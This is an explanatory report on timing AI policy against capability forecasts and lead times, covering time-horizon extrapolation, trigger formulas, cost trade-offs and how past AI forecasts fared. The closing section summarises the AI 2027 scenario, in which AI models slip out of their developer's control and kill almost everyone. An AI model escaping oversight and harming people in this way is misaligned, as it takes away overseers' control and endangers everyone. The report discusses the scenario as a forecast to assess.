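# Acting on AI capability forecasts when policy takes effect long after the decision

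## Capability forecasts and the delay before a policy works

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, such as "AI agents will complete month-long software projects by 2029" or "there is a 40 per cent chance that they will". Governments and AI developers need such forecasts because most of the measures available to them take a long time to take effect. A law that a parliament begins to draft today will govern the systems of two or three years from now, so its drafters have to judge in advance what those systems will be like.

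An AI capability can exist before it is widely used or changes society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages. A capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it; then it is built into products and workflows; then it affects productivity, labour markets or national security. (Language models drafted most of the study's prose and the researchers checked it, for the American research organisation RAND.) The gaps between these stages vary widely. American manufacturing as a whole showed productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. So an engineer who forecasts human-level AI for 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.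 The date that matters depends on the policy. Safeguards against a dangerous capability have to be ready when the capability first exists, since it can do harm before it is in wide use. Labour and education policy can be timed to the later effects.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecasting method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring something that has been growing and extending the line. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does this with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional that long. The doubling time is how long a measured capability takes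 to double. With a doubling time of six months, a one-hour horizon becomes four hours in a year. In general, a horizon H grows to H × 2^(t/d) after t months, where d is the doubling time in months.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, extends a trend line from 2025 data. AI agents could then finish half-hour software tasks about 80 per cent of the time, and the length of task had been doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. Newer estimates show faster growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts it at about four months for tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the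 time. The method has the advantage of being based on measurements, but it assumes that the trend continues and that the measured tasks resemble the work one cares about. The second assumption is doubtful, because test tasks mostly lack the incomplete information and scarce resources of a real software project.

Expert surveys ask researchers for their own dates or probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave, at the median, a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of machines that outperform people at every task. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. The two questions sound much alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Surveys of this kind also come without evidence that the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events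 they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Nobody can yet check this for forecasts of human-level AI.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, written rules settle who was right, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Online platforms such as Metaculus run a continuous version. Tournaments also identify superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In one pilot study, superforecasters gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while specialists in AI forecasting gave 20 per cent. Because each question needs rules to settle it, Metaculus has to define "general AI" by tests that someone can check. This sets a lower bar than most people have in mind, and Sarma and colleagues think it probably makes the platform's dates earlier than those of surveys. Metaculus's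 median forecast for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

The last form is the scenario or model. A model derives a date from explicit assumptions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), for example, estimated when AI developers would have computing power comparable to that of the human brain, and arrived at a median of around 2050. Later analyses that used newer trends in such models arrived at about 2030. Modest changes to the assumed efficiency of the brain can move the answer by decades. A scenario describes a course of events in enough detail for planners to rehearse a response. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030, which they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems still need close human support. In the second, progress slows,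 and they become useful assistants. In the third, it continues, and they complete professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, it accelerates, and they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD's analysis treats all four as plausible, so the scenarios are of little use to anyone who wants a date, but a ministry can use them to check whether a proposed law would still do some good in each case.

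These forms of forecast overlap in practice, and their track records so far differ. A decision-maker can use any of them to help estimate what the world will be like when a policy takes effect.

### The four parts of lead time

Lead time is the time from noticing the need for a measure to the measure taking effect. Economists have long worried about it, since a tax cut meant to fight a recession may arrive after the recession is over. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes the economist Milton Friedman on three types of lag, the first of which is the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need. Textbooks divide the rest in slightly different ways. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* describes a legislative lag, in which a bill passes, and an implementation lag, in which agencies receive the money and start their projects. Econlib's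 *What do you mean by policy lags* adds an impact lag, between the measure and its result. Together, these lags give four stages: noticing the need, deciding on a measure, putting it in place and waiting for it to take effect.

A hypothetical law illustrates how these delays add up. Suppose that a country wants outside auditors to inspect the security of any AI developer whose models reach a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. This is a threshold, meaning a capability level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where AI could carry out AI research and development autonomously. Suppose also that a model crosses the 40-hour threshold in January 2029.

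| Part of lead time | What happens | Months | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Testers measure the model and the ministry's advisers accept the result | 3 | April 2029 |
| Deciding | Officials draft a bill, consult on it and steer it through parliament | 12 | April 2030 |
| Putting in place | A regulator hires staff, writes an audit standard and licenses auditors | 9 | January 2031 |
| Taking effect | Auditors finish the first inspections and developers repair the faults | 6 | July 2031 |

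The total is 30 months, and the vote in parliament, which newspapers would report as the moment the country acted, comes halfway through. Noticing may also take longer than three months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so somebody would first have to build a test with longer tasks.

If the models' time horizon doubles every seven months, a horizon of one working week in January 2029 becomes about 20 working weeks by July 2031. If it doubles every four months, the horizon becomes 181 weeks, or about three and a half years. Neither figure is a prediction, and both would be wrong if the trend changed. But a legislator who writes the audit standard for the January 2029 model will have auditors looking for the wrong faults in July 2031. How wrong the standard is by then depends heavily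 on the doubling time, and good sources disagree about that.

A forecast can let officials start deciding on a policy before the need for it exists, which no amount of administrative efficiency can do. The last three parts of the audit law take 27 months, so officials would have to begin drafting in October 2026, based on a forecast alone, for the first round of inspections and repairs to be complete in January 2029.

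Some measures are far quicker. A developer's pause can take effect in days because all four parts happen inside one firm. Its own staff run the tests, often on internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A few executives decide, engineers stop jobs on computers the company already controls, and the effect on its models is immediate. But rivals carry on, and a firm that holds back a release risks losing customers to them, which gives it a reason to resume.

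A statute takes time because people who disagree have to negotiate it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Recent AI laws and chip export controls support this claim. A data centre secure enough to keep a determined foreign intelligence service away from a model is slow to build, even when the decision to build it is quick. It needs a site, a power supply, suitable hardware and vetted staff, and much of this work has to happen in order, so more money speeds it up only to a point. A verification system, which states use to check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, is probably the slowest of the three. Engineers must develop inspection methods that work, rival governments must accept them, and inspectors must then gain access to sites that their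 owners regard as secret. Bengio and colleagues expect international coordination to involve protracted negotiations even where less is at stake.

### Too early and too late

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily steer a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes costly because people and institutions have arranged their lives around the technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how it gathers constituencies with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge also called late change "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite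 Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), so a policy's lead time grows while the government waits. The period of easy control may also be short for general-purpose AI, which almost a billion people were using about three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably well after a mistake, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than these answers to it. The answers matter for forecasting because a decision that is easy to reverse does not need a very accurate forecast.

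Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", they write in 2026, whereas those who wait for conclusive data may "leave society vulnerable" to serious harm. Collingridge feared that a bad technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues fear this of a bad policy as well, so their version gives more weight to the case for waiting. But it understates the danger of waiting unless one adds the lead time, because a government that waits for conclusive data stays unprotected until the data arrive and then until its measure takes effect. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than the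 means of managing its risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating is self-defeating. Companies hold much of the relevant information and disclose it selectively, so a government that will not require disclosure until it has proof of harm may never get the proof. They want the first rules to be ones that produce evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take the opposing view that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. The two sides are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, because a duty to report test results commits a country to rather little. They disagree about measures that are expensive and slow, which are the ones for which a government most needs a forecast.

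Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the more basic objection that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. This objection has force against a probability of catastrophe, but less against a forecast that agents will complete week-long tasks by a certain year, which people can check when that year arrives.

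Three questions remain open for anyone who has to act before a capability exists. How can governments and developers decide now on measures that will work only later? Does anyone act sooner when forecasters publish the risks and their assumptions along with their forecasts? And how should the accuracy of past AI forecasts affect the choice of response?

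## Deciding when to start

Officials who know how long a measure takes can count back from the date they will need it to find when to start. They have to estimate how far AI will advance while they work and decide how much worse finishing late would be than finishing early. Much of the arithmetic comes from older problems, such as when to build a factory or how to steady an economy.

### Growth during the lead time

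Applied to a lead time of L months, with d again the doubling time, the growth formula becomes

capability at effect = capability now × 2^(L/d)

The exponent L/d is the number of doublings that fit into the lead time. For example, a measure might need 18 months to take effect, with the time horizon starting at 12 hours, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 71 hours when the measure takes effect, a little under two working weeks. If it doubles every four months, it will be about 270 hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, about 860 hours, or more than 21 working weeks. Over a lead time of only three months, the slowest and fastest of these rates would give 16 and 24 hours, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

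These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the starting point well. METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At a four-month doubling time, those limits grow to 113 and about 1,490 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to this larger suite. Small choices in the analysis also matter more once models fail few of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier ones less.

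METR has since extended its tests, with new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should give planners a more reliable starting value, though mainly for work that a computer can check.

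Planners can have more confidence in the doubling time than in the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, the forecast date for reaching a given horizon would be off by about five months.

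But even a well-measured doubling time can change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others, but several growth curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty climbs steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models improved within the easier range is probably too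 short for the longer tasks that concern policymakers.

If planners expect the growth rate to change, they can add up the doublings in each period. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to 7 during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. Nine months at each rate would give 3.9 doublings, raising a 12-hour time horizon to about 174 hours. If the doubling time instead fell from four months to two halfway through the 18 months, there would be 6.75 doublings and the horizon would reach about 1,290 hours.

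The starting value also has to describe the work that one is worried about. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At a success rate of 80 per cent, he puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment of his own, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The time horizon is longer at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Someone who is worried about automated AI research should therefore start the formula from about three hours. If the time horizon on real work stays a fixed fraction of the benchmark horizon, both have the same doubling time.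 Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the doubling time for real work longer.

### Setting an early trigger

A government can avoid naming a date if it agrees on a trigger, an observable condition that starts the measure. An early trigger lies far enough below the level of concern for the measure to be ready when models reach that level. The growth formula, turned round, gives its value:

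early trigger = level of concern × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose officials want a measure in effect before models reach a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, and the measure takes 12 months to put in place. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in those 12 months, so they should start when models reach 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, they can wait until models reach 49 hours. If it doubles every two months, they should start at 2.5 hours, which public models passed in 2025.

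A two-month doubling time is plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the time horizon speeds up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time falls to 2.1 months. The estimate covers a single company, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

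Officials who assume the wrong doubling time will start at the wrong moment. If they set the trigger for a 12-month measure at 49 hours and the true doubling time is four months, models reach 160 hours less than seven months later, and the measure is five months late. If they set it at 20 hours and the true doubling time is seven months, models take 21 months to reach 160 hours, and the measure is ready nine months early. A country that worries more about being late than early should set its trigger for the fastest growth it considers plausible, and accept that it may start some measures too soon.

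### Noticing the trigger late

A trigger helps only if somebody notices when a model has crossed it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases, and limited budgets can cause longer delays. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of such testing that relates the level of danger being tested for to the chance of detecting it. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) extends this model to simulate how late testers would detect a crossing when they cannot afford every test.

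Bova projected the ability of AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030, with ability doubling about every seven months. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run on an AI system. In the simulation, a full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the system completes 90 per cent of the time to those it completes 10 per cent of the time. Testers who are short of money drop the hardest tasks, which are the most expensive. The threshold was 2^20 seconds of human work, about 291 hours.

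The simulated testers estimated ability in two ways. One was METR's method, which fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. The other, which Bova considers close to business as usual, was a weighted score that adds up success rates and gives more credit for harder tasks. METR's method detected the crossing at about the right time even on small budgets. The weighted score detected it promptly only when the budget was almost complete. On smaller budgets, detection came late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all. Bova measured the lag only in runs that detected the crossing, so an average lag would make the weighted score look better than it is.

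The result for METR's method is probably too favourable, because the simulated success rates follow a logistic curve by construction, which is what the method assumes. METR has had more difficulty measuring real models, as the interval of 5 to 66 hours shows. The result for the weighted score is more convincing, because a model cannot earn points for solving hard tasks if the test has none. Testers should therefore record how long each task takes a person, even when they can include only a few long tasks.

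A delay in detection adds to the lead time, so the trigger should be set lower. If testers notice a crossing three months later than the plan allowed, the 12-month measure in the example needs 15 months of lead time. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger should then be 12 hours instead of 20.

### Weighing early against late

Some measures have no convenient trigger, and officials must choose a date from a probability distribution over arrival dates. Let each month of being ready too early cost a, for idle inspectors and firms that comply with rules they do not yet need. Let each month of being late cost b, for the harm that an unprotected country can expect. Now consider finishing one month later than planned. If the capability has already arrived, the extra month costs b, and if it has not, the extra month saves a. Writing F for the probability that the capability has arrived by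 the planned date, the delay is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F) is greater than bF. The best date is the one at which the two are equal:

F = a/(a + b)

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose that a capability's arrival date has a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of 36 months from now and a spread (sigma) of 0.7. There is then an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between about 15 and 88 months from now. The measure has a lead time of 18 months. If each month early does as much harm as each month late, officials should finish at month 36, when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches one half, and can start in 18 months. If each month late does nine times as much harm as each month early, they should finish at month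 14.7, when that probability reaches one tenth, so they should have started more than three months ago.

The earliest officials can finish is month 18, if they start now, and there is a 16 per cent chance that the capability will have arrived by then. Starting now is right if each month the policy is late is more than about 5.2 times as bad as each month it is early. Officials therefore only need to judge whether the ratio is above or below about five.

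The spread of the forecast matters as much as the cost ratio. The table shows the best starting date with the median fixed at 36 months and the lead time at 18.

| Cost of a late month | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.7 | Spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | In 18 months | In 18 months | In 18 months |
| Three times as much | In 11.4 months | In 4.5 months | Almost at once |
| Nine times as much | In 6.5 months | 3.3 months ago | 8 months ago |

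When finishing late does more harm than finishing early, the table supports starting sooner under a more uncertain forecast, because a wider forecast puts more probability on early dates. People often cite uncertainty as a reason to wait, and it is one when finishing early does more harm. If each month early does nine times as much harm as each month late, officials whose forecast has a spread of 0.7 should finish at month 88 and can wait almost six years to start. The next section covers how well past forecasts justified their stated spread.

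The rule gives one date, but the capability may arrive well before or after it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts people revised after METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects plans that rely on having time beyond 2027. He also rejects plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer.

Constant monthly costs describe irreversible harm poorly. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the first week, the loss is complete, and eleven more months without protection add little. Suppose the whole loss K falls on the day the capability arrives, unless the measure is ready. Finishing a month later then saves a, the monthly cost of being early, if the capability has not yet arrived, but incurs K if it arrives during that month. The best finishing date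 is when the monthly chance of arrival, given that the capability has not yet arrived, reaches a/K. In the worked example, this chance is about 2.3 per cent at month 18, so officials should start at once if the loss is more than about 43 times the monthly cost of being early.

There is no agreed value of K for the worst harms, and setting it to infinity would make every measure urgent regardless of the forecast. A government can instead decide what chance of being late it will tolerate. If it accepts 5 per cent, it should finish by month 11.4. An 18-month measure would miss that date, so the government would also need a faster one to cover the months until the first takes effect.

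### Which arrival date counts

The completion rule should use the arrival date that matches the harm. For theft, that is the date when the capability first exists, and METR's inquiry at Anthropic shows that this can be months before the public knows about it. Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company finished training the first in July 2026 and had not released it when METR reported in November. A ministry that used public models to decide when to start would have started at least three months late.

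Criminal misuse may start later, once a capability is widely available. That often happens when a developer releases an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If time horizons double every four months, a model four months behind has half the time horizon of the best models, and a model seven months behind has less than a third.

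This lag gives defenders some extra time. Suppose the measure that officials should finish by month 14.7 protects hospitals against attackers who use open-weight models. If the forecast gives the date when the capability first exists, a four-month lag moves the deadline to month 18.7, so the 18-month project is no longer overdue but has to start within the month. A seven-month lag would let it start in almost four months. If researchers count the lag from a closed model's public release, defenders also gain the time the model spent inside the company before then. But the lag can shrink quickly if a single developer publishes a strong model, and attackers who steal a model can use it before it is published.

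### What waiting is worth

The completion rule treats the forecast as fixed, but forecasts improve over time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. A planner who only compares expected benefits will develop too readily, because that comparison leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

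In the original example, option value was an argument for restraint by developers. Opponents of early AI regulation can use it too, because an agency or an industry standard is hard to undo. Supporters can reply that no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Option value favours the choice that is easier to reverse, but regulating early and waiting are both partly irreversible.

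Lead time affects the value of waiting. Suppose a government is considering a secure data centre that costs £60 million. It gives a 40 per cent chance that a dangerous capability arrives in exactly two years and a 60 per cent chance that it never arrives, and it will learn which in one year. Each year without the centre after the capability arrives would cost £120 million. If the centre takes one year to build, the government should wait, because it can still open the centre on time and will pay for it only if it is needed. Waiting has an expected cost of £24 million, while building at once would cost £60 million for certain, so the option value of waiting is £36 million.

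If the centre takes two years to build, the news is as informative as before but arrives too late to act on without loss. A government that waits for it opens the centre a year late whenever the centre is needed, which raises the expected cost to £72 million. Building at once is cheaper, at £60 million. If the government can also stop after the first year and save half the money, the expected cost of starting at once falls to £42 million.

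Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange's *Investment Lags* (1996) models a firm deciding when to build a plant while the price of its product fluctuates. In standard models, a less predictable price makes the firm wait longer. Bar-Ilan and Strange found that uncertainty deters investment less, and can even hasten it, when the plant takes years to build and the firm can abandon it. This is because a firm that waits for high prices misses some of them while it builds, whereas a firm that has already built can limit its losses by abandoning the plant if prices collapse. The same argument applies to a public measure only if the government can stop it, and governments are worse than firms at abandoning projects.

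Waiting also has no option value unless somebody learns something in the meantime. Karnofsky (2025) warns in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that many AI risks cannot be observed today but could become important soon. Officials who postpone a decision should be able to name the result they are waiting for and the month they expect it. A six-month wait for results on longer tasks might meet this standard, if the policy would still take effect in time.

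### When a correction makes things worse

Milton Friedman made a more basic objection to acting on forecasts in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953). He considered a government that tries to steady national income by spending more in bad years and less in good ones. Let income without the policy have a standard deviation σx, let the policy's own effect on income have a standard deviation σp, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The variance of income with the policy is then

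σx² + σp² + 2ρσxσp

Income's variance with the policy is smaller than σx², the variance without it, only if ρ is below −σp/(2σx). A policy half as strong as the fluctuations must have a correlation with them below −0.25, and one of equal strength must have a correlation below −0.5. A policy whose effects arrive at random times has a correlation of zero and always makes income less stable. Being right slightly more often than wrong is therefore not enough. Long lags make a policy more likely to destabilize income because they push the correlation towards zero.

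For a given negative correlation ρ, the best policy strength is σp = −ρσx, which removes a share ρ² of the variance. With a correlation of −0.5, a policy at half strength (σp = 0.5σx) removes a quarter of the variance, and one at full strength (σp = σx) removes none.

Friedman's argument applies to AI measures that governments repeatedly tighten and relax as their estimate of the risk changes. An export rule that officials revise every year using two-year-old data could be strict when the risk is low and lax when it is high. The argument is weaker against a measure that prepares for a one-way change. National income rises and falls around a trend, so a late stimulus can arrive in a boom. AI capabilities have mostly gone up, so a late safeguard usually still guards against some risk, though it may be the wrong one, as with an audit standard written for older models.

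William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) examines how strongly to act when a policy's effect is uncertain. Suppose a policymaker wants to close a gap, and the penalty for missing the target grows with the square of the miss. The policymaker should act on the best estimate of the gap, however uncertain it is, but should act less strongly when the policy's effect is uncertain, because a stronger policy also magnifies the error. If V is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average, and the effect is uncorrelated with other disturbances, the best policy is 1/(1 + V²) times as strong as the one that would close the gap on average. That is 80 per cent of full strength when V is 0.5, and half when V is 1. Central bankers still cite this result in favour of changing interest rates gradually.

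Brainard also found that a policymaker with several uncertain instruments should usually use more than one. With two independent instruments, each with a V of 1, the best plan is to give each a third of the full dose. Together they close two-thirds of the gap on average, compared with half for one instrument alone, and the expected penalty is a third lower.

The case for a smaller dose depends on the squared penalty, which treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad. When the harm is irreversible, doing too little is worse, and a country might reasonably choose a stronger measure because it doubts that the measure will work. Brainard's formula also covers only how strong a policy should be, not when it should start. A parliament that writes a milder audit law because it is unsure about audits still needs time to draft the law and train the auditors, so it has little reason to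 start later.

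## How past AI forecasts turned out

Officials who set a trigger or a starting date from a forecast need to know how far such forecasts usually miss and in which direction. Only forecasts with a written date and test can be scored, which rules out most of what people have said about AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and attached numbers to many of its dates. Company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Tesla's Elon Musk have also made dated claims.

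| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems), June 2022 | August 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (academic multiple choice), June 2022 | August 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Best score at recognising doctored images, June 2022 | August 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 70.4% | 66.6% |
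| Chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | Gold, July 2025 |
| The same | 2022 | Tournament specialists | 8.6% | Gold, July 2025 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 2025–26 | FRI panel | 14% | 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 2025–26 | FRI panel | 3.4 hours | 3 h 6 min by May 2026 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | About 75% |
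| Share of code that AI writes by September 2025 | March 2025 | Amodei | 90% | Not reached |
| Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | April 2019 | Musk | Over a million | None |

### Panels that expected slower progress

Steinhardt's forecasters competed for accuracy prizes on the platform Hypermind. They estimated the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions, the record was then 6.9 per cent. They expected it to nearly double by June 2022 and to reach about 50 per cent in 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3 per cent. Progress that the forecasters had expected to take almost four years took ten months.

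The size of that miss depends partly on when Google published its result. If Google had waited another week, the published record on the closing date would still have been 6.9 per cent, and the same forecast would have been too high. MMLU is more reliable evidence that the forecasters expected too little progress, and Steinhardt wrote afterwards that he had expected even less than they did. Models did worse than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether an image classifier can correctly label pictures altered to fool it.

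The tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad can be graded with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at gold-medal level, so the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the specialists 0.84. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal had been 2035 and the specialists' 2030.

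One bad score proves little, because an event with a true chance of 2.3 per cent still happens about once in 43 tries. But FRI later checked four AI benchmarks from the tournament, including this one. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 per cent chance and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The four results are not fully independent, since better language models drove all of them. Still, both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, underestimated it more than the specialists did. FRI's study of biological risk found a similar underestimate.

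FRI's newer panel has also underestimated progress. Its median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was less than half the score that models reached. The panel forecast that the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be 3 hours 24 minutes at the end of 2026, but by May of that year a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, models would gain the remaining 18 minutes in less than a month, so the panel's forecast was probably about half a year too slow.

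Anyone who plans with a published doubling time is using it as a forecast, and the published figures have fallen. METR first estimated that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted at the time that the doubling time since 2024 might be as short as three to five months, but it had only six data points. The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months in late 2025 and under five months in early 2026, and by May the newest models were above even the faster trend. A planner with a one-year lead time would have expected the length of tasks to grow 2.8 times using the institute's first figure and more than five times using its second.

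Forecasts on Metaculus moved in the opposite direction, toward later dates. In 2023, the median forecast for "weakly general" AI was 2026, but by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. The median for a more demanding question on general AI moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026, then back to October 2032. Part of the shift may come from the wording. The weaker question requires a single system to pass several tests, including learning an old Atari game, and developers have little reason to enter their best models for that.

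### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast AI as a detailed story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents at first only help its researchers. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027. By March the company has a system that writes software better than its best engineers, and it uses copies of that system to do AI research. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and loses control of its models, which kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds its models so that people can monitor them.

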